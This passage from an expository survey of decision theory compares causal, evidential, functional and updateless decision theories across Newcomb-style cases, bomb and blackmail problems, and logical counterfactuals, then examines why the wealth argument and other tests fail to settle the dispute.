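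The bet on the laws of nature is CDT's most serious unsolved problem, because even a committed causalist such as Schwarz shares the intuition that CDT's answer is wrong, and the proposed repairs conflict with one another. XOR blackmail is a similar problem for EDT, because its defenders can explain why the letter changes their advice but still have to recommend paying. Both sides have consistent positions on the identical programs and the bet on the past, and they disagree about what to hold fixed.

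## Theories that choose a policy instead of an act

Causalists hold a prediction fixed when they compare acts, while evidentialists let it vary with the act whenever the act is evidence about it. Functional decision theory (FDT) lets the prediction vary with the choice if both depend on the same decision procedure, but holds it fixed if the two are only correlated. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, people choose a whole policy, a plan for responding to each possible observation, and judge it by the probabilities they had before observing anything. *Cheating Death in Damascus* presents FDT as a generalisation of UDT, and people often use the names loosely, but it is possible to accept either idea without the other.

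### How functional decision theory works

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat a person's way of deciding as a mathematical function that takes in beliefs, aims and observations and returns an act. Someone who follows FDT chooses in four steps:

1. List the outputs the function might return.
2. For each one, suppose that the function returns it wherever anything computes the function or accurately models it.
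3. Leave everything else as it is, and work out the expected utility.
4. Choose the output with the highest expected utility.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If someone types 6288 + 1048 into each, both show 7336, although neither affects the other. They say that both displays "subjunctively depend" on the same function. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of the chooser is like the second calculator, so FDT recommends taking one box. The program with an identical copy sends the money for the same reason.

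FDT disagrees with EDT when a choice is correlated with an outcome that doesn't depend on any model of that choice. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion isn't based on a prediction of what Susan will do, so her chance of cancer is the same whichever output she supposes her decision procedure has, and FDT recommends smoking. In XOR blackmail, whether the house has termites doesn't depend on whether the homeowner would pay the blackmailer, so FDT recommends refusing.

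Gibbard and Harper argued that nobody can consistently take one box and also smoke. In each case, something the act doesn't affect determines whether the chooser gets the large prize, and she decides only whether to take a small one. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that even a follower of CDT would treat the cases differently if she could commit early enough. Before the predictor examined her, she would commit to one-boxing, but she would not commit to giving up smoking, because only the first commitment would improve her prospects. The cases therefore differ in a way causalists recognise, though a causalist can still say that the difference stops mattering once the prediction has been made.

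### Choosing before the evidence comes in

Derek Parfit devised a case in which a driver finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert. She is very good at reading people, and she will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her $1,000 when they arrive. Under either CDT or EDT, paying gains him nothing once he is in town, so he would not pay. If she can tell this in advance, she leaves him to die. Under FDT he would pay, so she rescues him.

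This verdict requires the hitchhiker to set aside his knowledge that he is already in town. *Operationalizing FDT*, an attempt to define the theory's suppositions more exactly, makes the requirement explicit. When he supposes that he refuses to pay, he has to "forget" every observation that depends on his choice, including the sight of the town around him.

UDT makes this a general rule, and its most demanding consequence comes in a case called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks you for $100. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000, provided she has predicted that you would have paid on tails. She explains all this, tells you truthfully that the coin landed tails, and asks for the money. If she never makes mistakes, the two policies have these values before the toss:

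- Paying on tails: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950
- Refusing on tails: $0

UDT therefore recommends paying. With these sums, paying is the better policy whenever the predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time. But you know that the coin landed tails, so paying would only cost you $100, and CDT and EDT both recommend refusing. Both would have recommended committing to pay if you had had the chance before the prediction.

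One-boxers usually defend their choice by pointing out that people who take one box nearly always find a million dollars in it. They can't defend this payment that way, because nobody who hands over the $100 gets anything for it. The benefit would have come only in a course of events that the payer knows did not happen. So someone can accept the case for one-boxing and still think that UDT is wrong to recommend paying.

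| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT, choosing policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| Identical programs | Take the $1,000 | Send the money | Send the money |
| Smoking lesion, without the tickle defence | Smoke | Abstain | Smoke |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, once in town | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

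The last column specifies policies because FDT comes in two forms. In the simpler form, the chooser varies the function's output only for the observations she actually has. In the form that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, she varies the whole policy, as in UDT. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes a case where this difference seems to matter. A thousand agents all decide in the same way and cannot communicate. Each learns her own number, from 1 to 1,000, and can pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, each agent who didn't receives $1 million, and volunteers receive nothing.

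Agents who choose a policy can settle on "number 1 volunteers and nobody else does", which is worth about $999,000 to each of them before they learn their numbers. loops thinks agents using the simpler form would treat differently numbered agents as independent, so none would volunteer and none would receive anything. Even the policy form works only if all thousand agents break ties the same way, because "number 2 volunteers" is an equally good policy. An agent who already knows she is the designated volunteer has no selfish reason to adopt the theory, just as someone who has seen the coin land tails has no selfish reason to start paying.

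### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

FDT's second step involves supposing that your decision procedure, treated as a function, returns a particular output. If that function is fixed and in fact returns "two boxes" in Newcomb's problem, then "it returns one box" is mathematically false, like "6288 + 1048 = 7337". Philosophers call a conditional that starts from something impossible a counterpossible, and researchers on FDT call the ones they need logical counterfactuals. There is no agreed account of what would follow if such a supposition were true.

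Yudkowsky and Soares can calculate FDT's verdicts if they are given a graph of what depends on the function's output, but they say they don't know how to construct such a graph in general, or whether a satisfactory method exists. They call this "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory". Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, likewise treats the lack of a theory of counterpossibles as one of FDT's main challenges.

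Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) explains why standard tools don't fill the gap. Mathematicians suppose impossible things, such as that there is a largest prime, in order to derive a contradiction. But every statement follows from a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions worked like that, supposing that the function returned "two boxes" would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. If such inferences are blocked, the chooser must remain certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out, so her credences no longer obey the ordinary laws of probability. It is also unclear what else she may hold fixed when she supposes that the function gives a different answer in one problem, such as its actual answers in other problems.

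In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata (2026), draws the stronger conclusion that FDT is ill-defined and that nobody can adequately formalise it. FDT depends on what would follow from suppositions such as "this program halts and returns 1" when the program in fact returns 0. Taylor argues that there is no fact about what would follow, so the question that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open is not well posed. She is criticising the specific formula in their paper, and she exempts UDT and an evidential version of logical decision theory.

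*Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, an earlier post by Taylor, describes how an agent can go wrong if it derives the needed conditionals from what it can prove about itself. Suppose an agent choosing between $5 and $10 becomes certain that it will take the $5. In standard logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, so the agent can conclude that if it takes the $10, something terrible will happen. It therefore takes the $5, which makes its original certainty correct. Researchers call a conditional like the one about the $10 a spurious counterfactual.

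Experience also cannot directly expose a bad counterfactual. In *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court*, a story by transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), a delivery robot spends an hour on a trip that should take 15 minutes, then claims that the short route would have taken six hours. The robot is deterministic and could not have taken the short route, so there is no trip to check its claim against.

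*Operationalizing FDT* proposes treating logical facts somewhat as statisticians treat events. Statisticians can often infer which events cause which from patterns of conditional independence, that is, from which events stop being informative about one another once others are known. A reasoner who is uncertain about mathematics might find similar patterns among logical facts. But she would have to look for them from a state in which she didn't yet know the facts, and nobody has worked out how to return her to that state. The post's own formulation of FDT still relies on intuition to draw the graph of how logical facts depend on one another.

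These difficulties make some of FDT's verdicts more doubtful than others. Any plausible account of logical counterfactuals would have two exact copies of a program return the same output, so the advice to send money to the copy is fairly secure. No comparable constraint settles the verdict when a predictor relies on rough similarity or on a person's reputation. Taylor's objection is a bigger problem for claims about large numbers of distant agents who reason only somewhat alike than for claims about twins.

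### Which processes run the same procedure

Even with an account of logical counterfactuals, a follower of FDT would have to know which other processes depend on her decision procedure. William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that often there is no fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. If people in that country use the sign to mark positive numbers, the calculator runs the same algorithm as ours, but if they use it as we do, it computes the negative of each answer. The physical process is the same either way. If the match between a chooser and a predictor's simulation also depends on how someone reads the symbols, FDT gives no determinate advice.

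*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* replies that the chooser needs a mapping between her own inputs and outputs and those of the other process, one that she can check and gain by acting on. She doesn't need a fact about which algorithm the process is "really" running. The obvious mapping between the two calculators is to add or remove the minus sign. If she finds no such mapping, she follows CDT. This makes the theory more usable, but people who differ in their skill at finding mappings will get different advice in the same situation, and much of what a definition would have settled is left to human judgement.

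MacAskill also points out that a predictor doesn't have to model anyone's reasoning. Suppose that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and that the predictor looks only at nationality. The prediction then doesn't depend on how the chooser reasons, so on the natural reading FDT recommends taking both boxes. It would recommend the same with Neal's feasible predictor, which sorts people into categories. MacAskill thinks this undermines the motivation for FDT, because the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made her forecast.

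*Pragmatic FDT* accepts two-boxing in the nationality case, since a Scot who took both boxes would still find the million there. That answer is consistent, but FDT then supports one-boxing in fewer cases than its verdict in the standard problem suggests. People who want to take one box whenever the odds favour it need EDT.

FDT also leads to abrupt changes in advice. MacAskill imagines a physical condition that makes people inclined to one-box and also puts money in their boxes. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. If an agent instead inspects the condition, predicts the choice and fills the box, FDT presumably recommends taking one. In a series of cases where the mechanism gradually comes to resemble an agent, a tiny physical change would at some point reverse the advice. On the pragmatic version, the advice reverses when the chooser's decision starts to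 make a difference to the forecast. That would explain a change, but the more gradual the series, the harder it is to say where the change should come.

### Bomb

In MacAskill's best-known counterexample, you must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but the bomb inside will burn you slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to find out which box you would take and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, so you have no reputation to protect.

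CDT and EDT both recommend taking Right and paying the $100. MacAskill argues that FDT recommends Left, because if your function returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, there would be no bomb, and you would save $100. Someone disposed to take Left faces one chance in 10²⁴ of burning to death, while someone disposed to take Right always pays $100. As a policy chosen in advance, Left is therefore better unless death is as bad as losing $10²⁶. But you can see the bomb, so you know that taking Left would kill you. By recommending Left anyway, FDT violates Guaranteed Payoffs, MacAskill's principle that someone who is certain what each act will bring should choose the act with the best result.

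Defenders answer that the person who sees the bomb is like a gambler who has lost a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one, and that losing doesn't show the bet was unwise. *Pragmatic FDT* compares the case with ransomware. A criminal predicts whether a company would pay $100 to recover its data, and attacks only if he expects payment. A company that never pays is almost never attacked, but if the criminal misjudges it, it loses far more than $100. We might admire the policy and still regret that loss. But for the parallel to work, the post has to add that the criminal loses money when a company refuses to pay, whereas MacAskill's predictor is dead and has nothing to lose. The person in front of the boxes can also still pay $100 and live, while the gambler can't take back his bet.

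The description of the case also leaves out what the simulated chooser saw. If the simulation saw no bomb and no note, you can plan to take Left when you see no bomb and Right when you see one. That plan costs nothing if the predictor is accurate, and it never kills you. FDT requires you to take Left and burn only if the simulation saw what you now see. In that version, you couldn't tell by looking whether you were the person or the simulation, which gives a defender of FDT another argument for Left. MacAskill can stipulate that you know you are the person, and then the recommendation looks as bad as he says.

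### Schwarz's blackmail and procreation cases

Schwarz makes the same complaint with lower stakes. Donald has done something that would ruin him if it became known, and a blackmailer asks for a single payment of $1. Donald knows he will never be in such a situation again. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, so people who would refuse are seldom blackmailed. Under FDT, Donald should refuse for that reason. Schwarz thinks this is absurd, since Donald is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

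Schwarz also argues that we can get the benefits of refusal without a new decision theory. A follower of CDT who is proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse to give in to blackmail, and so will seldom be blackmailed. If twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma care about each other's sentences as much as their own, CDT recommends that both stay silent. This explains why evolution might have favoured people who behave as FDT recommends in such cases, but it doesn't settle what a purely selfish person should do. Schwarz also accepts that his proud agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

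His procreation case is harder for defenders to dismiss. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would much rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably never have been born. So under FDT he should have children and be miserable, even though he already exists and his choice can't change that. Someone who followed CDT would stay childless and live much better.

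Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a decision problem is fair if it rewards or punishes people for what they decide, and unfair if it does so for the procedure they use. They would call it unfair to reward people for always picking the alphabetically first option. This distinction doesn't clearly rule out as unfair the procreation case, in which the man's birth depended on what the shared procedure recommended. A defender of FDT can question whether a father and son ever reason exactly alike, but that would show only that the case is rare, and wouldn't change FDT's advice in it.

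### Dai's open problems

Dai himself no longer regards UDT as a clear advance. He thinks it has revealed several puzzles that decision theorists had not noticed, and that most of them are still far from solved.

One question about updateless decision theory (UDT) concerns self-locating values, which are aims that refer to oneself, such as wanting this particular person to be well off. Suppose someone is about to be copied. She wants each copy to get half her money, but after the copying, each selfish copy wants all of it. She therefore disagrees with her later selves even if nobody has made a mistake. UDT avoids the conflict by assigning value only to whole histories of the world, described from no one's point of view. Humans do seem to have self-locating values, so Dai asks how the theory applies to them.

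A related puzzle concerns beliefs about one's own place in the world. Suppose a sleeper will wake once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of any earlier waking. On one common view, when she wakes she should think tails twice as likely as heads. *Operationalizing FDT* notes that if she also counts the effect of her decision at both tails wakings, she will accept a bet on tails at four-to-one odds, although she would only break even at two-to-one. UDT avoids this double counting by not updating. It treats her apparent belief about where she is as a measure of how much she cares about each possible situation, and Dai asks where such preferences are supposed to come from.

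Commitment races arise when agents bargain by reasoning about each other. Suppose two agents each demand a share of $100 and get nothing if their demands add up to more than that. If one has irrevocably committed to demanding $90, the other does best to demand only $10. Each therefore gains by committing before working out what the other will do, but if both commit to $90, both get nothing. Choosing a policy from an early standpoint doesn't solve this, because one still has to decide how early. The agents may race to commit before finishing a calculation rather than before receiving a message, so UDT would need a rule for which mathematical conclusions an agent should disregard, as well as which observations.

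The puzzle that bears most directly on the dispute with CDT involves a mixed population. Suppose that 90% of people follow UDT and 10% follow CDT, that nobody can tell which is which, and that they meet in random pairs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier. The UDT followers stay silent, because most of their partners reason as they do, while the CDT followers confess:

- A UDT follower has a 90% chance of serving one year and a 10% chance of serving eight, so he expects to serve 1.7 years.
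- A CDT follower has a 90% chance of going free and a 10% chance of serving five years, so he expects to serve half a year.

Staying silent is still the right policy for the UDT followers, since everyone would serve five years if they all confessed. Yet the CDT followers do better, and none of them has a selfish reason to switch to UDT. If the proportions are reversed, too few of the UDT followers' partners reason as they do, so they confess as well. Everyone then serves five years, and the UDT followers gain nothing from their theory.

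Dai is inclined to think this is not a serious flaw. You always benefit if people believe that your choices match theirs when you know they don't, much as you benefit from being able to cheat undetected. But the problem does weaken the argument that UDT is better because its followers do better.

Dai's list also includes the lack of an account of logical counterfactuals and UDT's assumption that an agent can inspect its own program. People can't do that, so it is unclear how they should judge whether their decisions depend on the same procedure as someone else's.

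### Kosoy's reply and infra-Bayesian agents

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who studies what idealised agents can learn, disagrees with Dai about the direction of progress. She thinks later work on learning agents supports the intuition behind UDT and many of its recommendations, though she accepts that the problems are unsolved and doesn't defend the theory's old formulations. That work uses infra-Bayesianism, a framework for agents who can't describe the world fully enough to assign it a single set of probabilities. Such an agent considers a range of probability models and chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result across them.

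To deal with the mixed population, Kosoy sketches agents that bargain: they start with ambitious demands and lower them until some group can guarantee its members what they ask for. Two of three players might then cooperate while the third defects, depending on their initial assumptions. A CDT agent would lose nothing by becoming one of these agents if it started from suitable assumptions. No single set of assumptions is best, but Kosoy thinks this is unavoidable. In a game of Chicken, for example, any sensible driver swerves to avoid an opponent that never swerves, and so does worse than that opponent.

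Her sketch was unfinished, and she corrected some of her earlier claims while presenting it. She acknowledged a serious difficulty in the version of the theory that deals with self-location: an agent can want more computations to run but apparently can't want fewer. This fits human aims badly, because people would rather some experiences never happened. Dai was not persuaded that the approach would avoid new problems, so the exchange gives UDT some support but leaves his list largely intact.

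Researchers have since built simple infra-Bayesian agents. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested one in a world where the more rewarding of two options might also carry a risk of catastrophe. When 99% of worlds were dangerous, the infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe in 4% of runs. A conventional agent with the wrong figure, 1%, had one in 65% of runs, but a conventional agent with the correct figure did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe, caution lowered the infra-Bayesian agent's reward. Its median shortfall from the best possible reward was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a conventional agent with accurate beliefs.

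Aryal and colleagues also gave their agent a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the visible box and up to $10 in the other. It took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeded 55%, the same threshold as under EDT. The agent started with all the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy, and the fact that the prediction depended on its policy, so it had nothing to learn. The experiment shows that it is possible to program an agent to choose policies this way. A causalist would object to the program's assumption that the agent should evaluate its options as if the prediction varied with them.

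## Why the usual tests have not settled the dispute

A program that takes one box in Newcomb's problem will usually earn more than a program that takes both, and one-boxers have long offered this as evidence that they are right. Comparing earnings is the most popular of several tests for choosing between decision theories. Like the others, it relies on an assumption about good decisions that the other side rejects.

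### The argument from wealth

In 2012 Arif Ahmed and Huw Price put the argument in steps, which Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, reproduces in much this form:

1. In Newcomb problems, people who take one box earn more on average than people who take both.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So CDT commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option.

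Ahmed and Price infer that taking one box is rational. Philosophers call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, after the question one-boxers use to taunt two-boxers.

Causalists accept the first two steps but object to judging which act is better by comparing the average earnings of people who had different sums available to them. Nearly everyone who took one box was choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while nearly everyone who took both was choosing between nothing and $1,000. Wolfgang Schwarz, in the post *Why ain'cha rich?*, compares the argument to advising people to fly first class because first-class passengers are rich. The two sides needn't disagree about any of the facts. In *Riches and Rationality*, a contestant who took one box agrees that she would have been $1,000 richer by taking both boxes, whatever the prediction was, and still thinks she chose well.

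David Lewis made the causalist reply famous. Two-boxers never had a chance to take a million, he wrote, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". But Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, also explains why this won't persuade an evidentialist. One might expect everyone to agree that a good enough predictor could enrich people for being irrational, whatever rationality turns out to be. Suppose, then, that a predictor announces that she will leave a million for anyone she expects to make the choice EDT condemns:

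- If EDT condemns taking one box, she rewards one-boxers. Taking one box is then excellent evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it.
- If EDT condemns taking both, she rewards two-boxers, and EDT recommends taking both.
- If EDT ranks the choices equally, she never leaves a million, so EDT favours taking both for the extra $1,000.

Each possibility contradicts itself, so no such predictor can exist. A causalist can consistently say that a predictor has arranged for rational people to be poor, but an evidentialist who is about to choose can never consistently say this about herself. Lewis regretfully concluded that the argument ends in a standoff.

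### Cases where evidentialists are poorer

Lewis's proof concerns someone who is convinced that the predictor has foreseen her choice and who can't see what is in the box. Evidentialists can foreseeably end up poorer if they receive certain information before they choose. *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) describes Mary, who bets repeatedly on baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees win 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees gains $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox gains $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells Mary whether she will win it.

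If Mary hears that she will win, the Yankees bet is worth $1 under EDT and the Red Sox bet is worth $2. If she hears that she will lose, they are worth −$2 and −$1. She therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and loses an average of 70 cents. A causalist who uses the Yankees' 90% chance of winning bets on them every time and gains an average of 70 cents. Arntzenius has to assume that the causalist has no opinion about which bet he will make. If the causalist knew he was about to back the Yankees, he could infer from "you will lose" that the Yankees were going to lose.

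Ahmed answers that what counts as foreseeable depends on what the chooser knows at the time. Once Mary knows she will win, the Red Sox bet has the better expected return. Schwarz objects that this means judging a decision by its expected payoff given the act and the chooser's information, as EDT does. The argument from wealth then has EDT as a premise. It seemed persuasive because it appeared to require only counting who was rich.

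Weatherson's own example is a game with a coin. You see how a fair coin lands, but a predictor doesn't. You publicly choose Up or Down, and she then guesses heads or tails. She has already forecast, almost perfectly, what you would choose after each result. If your choice tells her nothing about the coin, or surprises her, she guesses at random. After heads, Up pays you 40 if she guesses heads and 400 if she guesses tails, while Down pays nothing, so everyone chooses Up. After tails, your expected payoffs depend on her forecast:

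| Your choice after tails | She expected Up | She expected Down |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 34 | 40 |
| Down | 22 | 44 |

After tails, an evidentialist compares 34 with 44 and chooses Down, because the forecast of her choice is almost certainly right. Her choice therefore always reveals the coin, and she receives 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. Dmitri Gallow defends a causal theory that in effect adds up each row and favours Up, because 34 + 40 is more than 22 + 44. Someone who follows this theory chooses Up whatever the coin shows, so the predictor has to guess. The follower averages 220 after heads and 34 after tails, or 127 overall.

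Gallow's follower earns all of this advantage after heads, when both players choose the same act. If the payoff of 400 were less than 60, the evidentialist would do better on average, although neither theory's advice would change. Weatherson concludes that average earnings show which theory it would have been best to adopt at the start, whereas EDT and CDT are both theories about which act is best now. He doesn't think his game refutes EDT, and Gallow's theory still earns less than EDT in Newcomb's problem. He is criticizing evidentialists who cite earnings as evidence against CDT but ignore them here. Defenders of FDT can use the argument from earnings more consistently, because they already think we should judge choices by the policies behind them.

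The game also shows that "CDT" is too vague a name for a contest of this kind. Causalists all take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Weatherson counts four different verdicts among them in cases like the one in the table, where each act looks better if the predictor expected it. Arntzenius's theory agrees with EDT in favouring Down, others agree with Gallow, others permit either act, and James Joyce makes the answer depend on what the chooser expected to do when she began to deliberate.

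### Who faces the same problem

Comparing earnings is fair only if the people compared face the same problem. Schwarz imagines a dinner at which followers of CDT choose from an excellent menu and followers of EDT choose between rotten meat and stale bread. The followers of CDT eat better, but only because they have better options. Everyone would call that comparison unfair, and the fairness condition that Yudkowsky and Soares propose rules it out. But the condition doesn't settle which features of a situation must be the same for everyone, and which theory's followers do better depends on which features those are.

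| What has to be the same for everyone | Who earns more in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|
| What the chooser knows when she chooses (Ahmed) | One-boxers |
| Everything the choice can't affect, including what is in the box (Schwarz) | Two-boxers, by $1,000 |
| The general set-up, even if people see different things (FDT) | One-boxers, even if both boxes are transparent |

When the boxes are transparent, followers of both CDT and EDT take both boxes and nearly always find the larger prize missing, while followers of FDT take one and nearly always find a million. Ahmed can say that someone who sees a million and someone who sees an empty box are in different situations, so their earnings aren't comparable. A causalist says the same about the original problem, where the contents differ but nobody can see them. Ahmed objects that justifying a comparison only among people whose boxes have the same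 contents requires assuming CDT. Schwarz agrees, but replies that justifying the other comparisons requires a similar assumption.

This seems right, and it explains why adding more rounds or players wouldn't help. Adam Bales's *Richness and rationality* (2018) also concludes that the argument from wealth leaves the debate over CDT unresolved.

### Imposing a theory on everyone

Sjölander complains that philosophers often call one decision theory better than another without defining "better". He proposes imagining a policymaker who can instil a decision theory in a whole population, perhaps through education. He scores each theory d by E(U | do(D = d)), the average utility if an intervention made d everyone's decision theory.

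Sjölander proves that CDT scores at least as well as EDT if people have correct beliefs about the quantities their theory uses and the theory affects their welfare only through the acts it leads to. As he defines the theories, everyone in a population that follows one of them then chooses the same act. CDT picks the act that would produce the highest average welfare if everyone performed it, so EDT can at best match it.

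Both theories do worse than a third, called personal decision theory. Suppose that smoking would benefit 60 people in 100 and harm the other 40. Under CDT, all 100 smoke. Under personal decision theory, each person does what would be best for her, so only the 60 smoke. But this result assumes that everyone knows exactly how each act would turn out for her, and people who knew that would have little need for a theory of choice under uncertainty.

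In Newcomb's problem, the second condition can fail, because a person's decision theory may affect the forecast as well as the choice. Let Δ be the amount by which making a person follow CDT instead of EDT would raise the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing. A person who follows CDT gains the visible $1,000 but loses Δ × $1,000,000 on average from the other box. EDT therefore scores higher if Δ is above 0.001, and CDT does if it is below.

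A predictor who looks only at age, sex and education may be very accurate in the existing population. If the policymaker changed everyone's decision theory, these facts would stay the same, so Δ would be zero and people following CDT would get $1,000 more than people following EDT. If the predictor instead reads signs of how people reason, such as eye movements or neural activity, Δ could be close to 1, and people following EDT would then get almost $999,000 more.

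The measure makes the question precise, but a causalist can accept the result and still take both boxes. She already agrees that she would benefit from becoming a one-boxer before the predictor examines her. If the policymaker imposed a theory after the forecast, Δ would be zero with any predictor and CDT would again do better. The choice of when to intervene therefore settles the point in dispute. An evidentialist may also object to using an intervention as the measure, since evaluating options by imagining interventions is CDT's own method.

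### Sure losses

If someone could reliably take money from a theory's followers, that might seem to refute the theory without any appeal to averages. In an example from Arntzenius, you have a standing order for orange juice. Today you would pay 10 cents to change the order for the day after tomorrow to coffee, but you know that tomorrow you will pay 10 cents to change it back. A merchant who offers both trades can take 20 cents from you and bring you the orange juice you would have had anyway.

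The loss shows that your preferences on the two days conflict, but it doesn't by itself show which of them is mistaken. You might also avoid the loss by foreseeing the second trade and refusing the first. Arntzenius accepts this, but still finds it worrying to have preferences you expect to reverse. An expected loss to a predictor, like the box buyer's, proves even less, because the predictor has useful information about the buyer's choices that the buyer lacks.

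Both EDT and CDT face the objection that they lead people to make choices they can foresee regretting. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the prizes are $10 and $1 and the predictor is right 90% of the time. Mary, who follows EDT, types her choice into a computer, then sees what is in the boxes before anyone reads what she typed. Before she looks, she values one box at $9 and both at $2. Whatever she sees, she will then value both boxes at $1 more than one. So she knows in advance that she will wish she had typed "both", even though typing it would have lost her money on average. A causalist prefers both boxes throughout. But the causalist faces a similar problem with the button that kills psychopaths, because deciding to press it gives him a reason to wish he had decided otherwise. Arntzenius counts this as a real problem for CDT, although he dismisses the argument from wealth.

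Ian Wells devised a two-stage case in which an evidentialist pays in the first round to limit her options in the second, because she foresees a choice that she now thinks bad, while a causalist does not pay. Ahmed replies that the comparison is unfair, since the two players have different evidence about what they will do later. Weatherson points out that Newcomb's problem has the same feature, since a committed two-boxer expects the opaque box to be empty and a committed one-boxer expects it to be full. If such differences make a comparison unfair, the argument from wealth fails in Newcomb's problem, the case that inspired it.

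A sequence of choices can also change what a theory recommends at each step. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz discusses a Newcomb problem with a $100 prize, followed by a bet that pays $25 if the prediction was right and loses $75 if it was wrong. If an agent knows she will make the bet and is confident that the predictor expects her to take one box, she can expect $125 from taking one box and only $25 from taking both. CDT then appears to recommend taking one box. So a loss over several rounds counts against CDT only if we also assume some view about how its followers should plan, and causalists disagree about that too.

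### Intuitions that pull in opposite directions

Philosophers often test a theory by asking whether its advice seems sensible in a particular case. *Newcomb University* (Elga 2019), a short play, shows how little this may settle. Professor Causey works in a building where each electrical outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches and predicts whether they will touch it. If it predicts a touch, it gives them a shock if they touch it and a slightly worse shock if they don't. If it predicts no touch, it is harmless and plays a pleasant melody when touched. Touching is better in either case, so Causey puts his finger in every outlet and gets a shock every time, while visitors who leave the outlets alone never get one.

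His colleague Professor Evidentia wants to spare a visitor pain. Last week a device predicted whether Evidentia would shock the visitor today, and it gave the visitor 20 shocks if it predicted that she wouldn't. Evidentia doesn't know what happened, so she reasons that the visitor's total is almost certainly 1 if she uses her stun gun and 20 if she doesn't. She prepares to fire it. When the visitor tries to tell her what happened last week, she covers her ears, because if she knew, she would no longer see any point in firing.

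Both professors seem absurd. Yet Elga holds that the two cases have the same structure, apart from incidental details, and almost no decision theorist has a view that condemns both acts. He suspects that these details mislead us in at least one case. For example, readers may half believe that the outlets are ordinary, and nobody should touch an ordinary outlet. So defenders of either theory need to explain why its advice seems wrong in some cases, as well as why it seems right in others.

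Other philosophers would rather change the theory than explain the intuitions away. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, thinks that Newcomb cases support CDT and Ahmed's examples support EDT, and he proposes a new account meant to give the right answer in all of these cases. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis that EDT recommends irrationally managing the news, but deny that Newcomb's problem shows this, since FDT also recommends taking one box. So even critics of EDT disagree about which of its verdicts count against it. Intuitions about ordinary choices, such as whether to take an umbrella, would still count against a theory that got them wrong, but the theories in dispute agree about those choices.

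### Axioms and voting rules

Axioms might seem a safer basis for choosing a decision theory than reactions to strange stories. A representation theorem shows that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, we can describe her as maximising expected utility for some credences and utilities. The statistician Leonard Savage proved the best-known theorem of this kind in 1954. In his framework, we divide the world into states and weight each outcome by the probability of the state in which it occurs.

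Arntzenius uses a bet like Mary's, but without a predictor, to show what this leaves out. If the states are "the Yankees win" and "the Red Sox win", Savage's formula gives a bet on the Yankees a value of 70 cents and a bet on the Red Sox a value of −70 cents. If the states are "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet", the Red Sox bet is better by $1 in both, so the same formula gives it the higher value. Causalists solve the problem by allowing only states that describe how outcomes depend causally on the acts. Evidentialists instead use the probability of each state given the act, which gives the same answer however the world is divided into states.

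EDT and CDT each have their own representation theorem. Jeffrey's version of EDT draws on one by the mathematician Ethan Bolker, and Joyce published one for CDT in 1999. The theorems show that both theories are coherent, but they leave the choice between them open, because someone who rejects a theory can reject one of the axioms behind it.

Briggs's *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* (2010) offers a general reason why every theory has counterexamples. Briggs treats a decision rule as a voting rule in which the voters are the people you might become by choosing each act. In the case of Paul and his button, Paul's future self will value pressing at −94.5 if he presses and at 7.8 if he refrains. Under CDT, Paul in effect averages these values, weighted by his present credence that he will become each self, which gives the 4.5 calculated earlier. Under EDT, each future self judges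 only the act it performed, so Paul compares −94.5 with 0.

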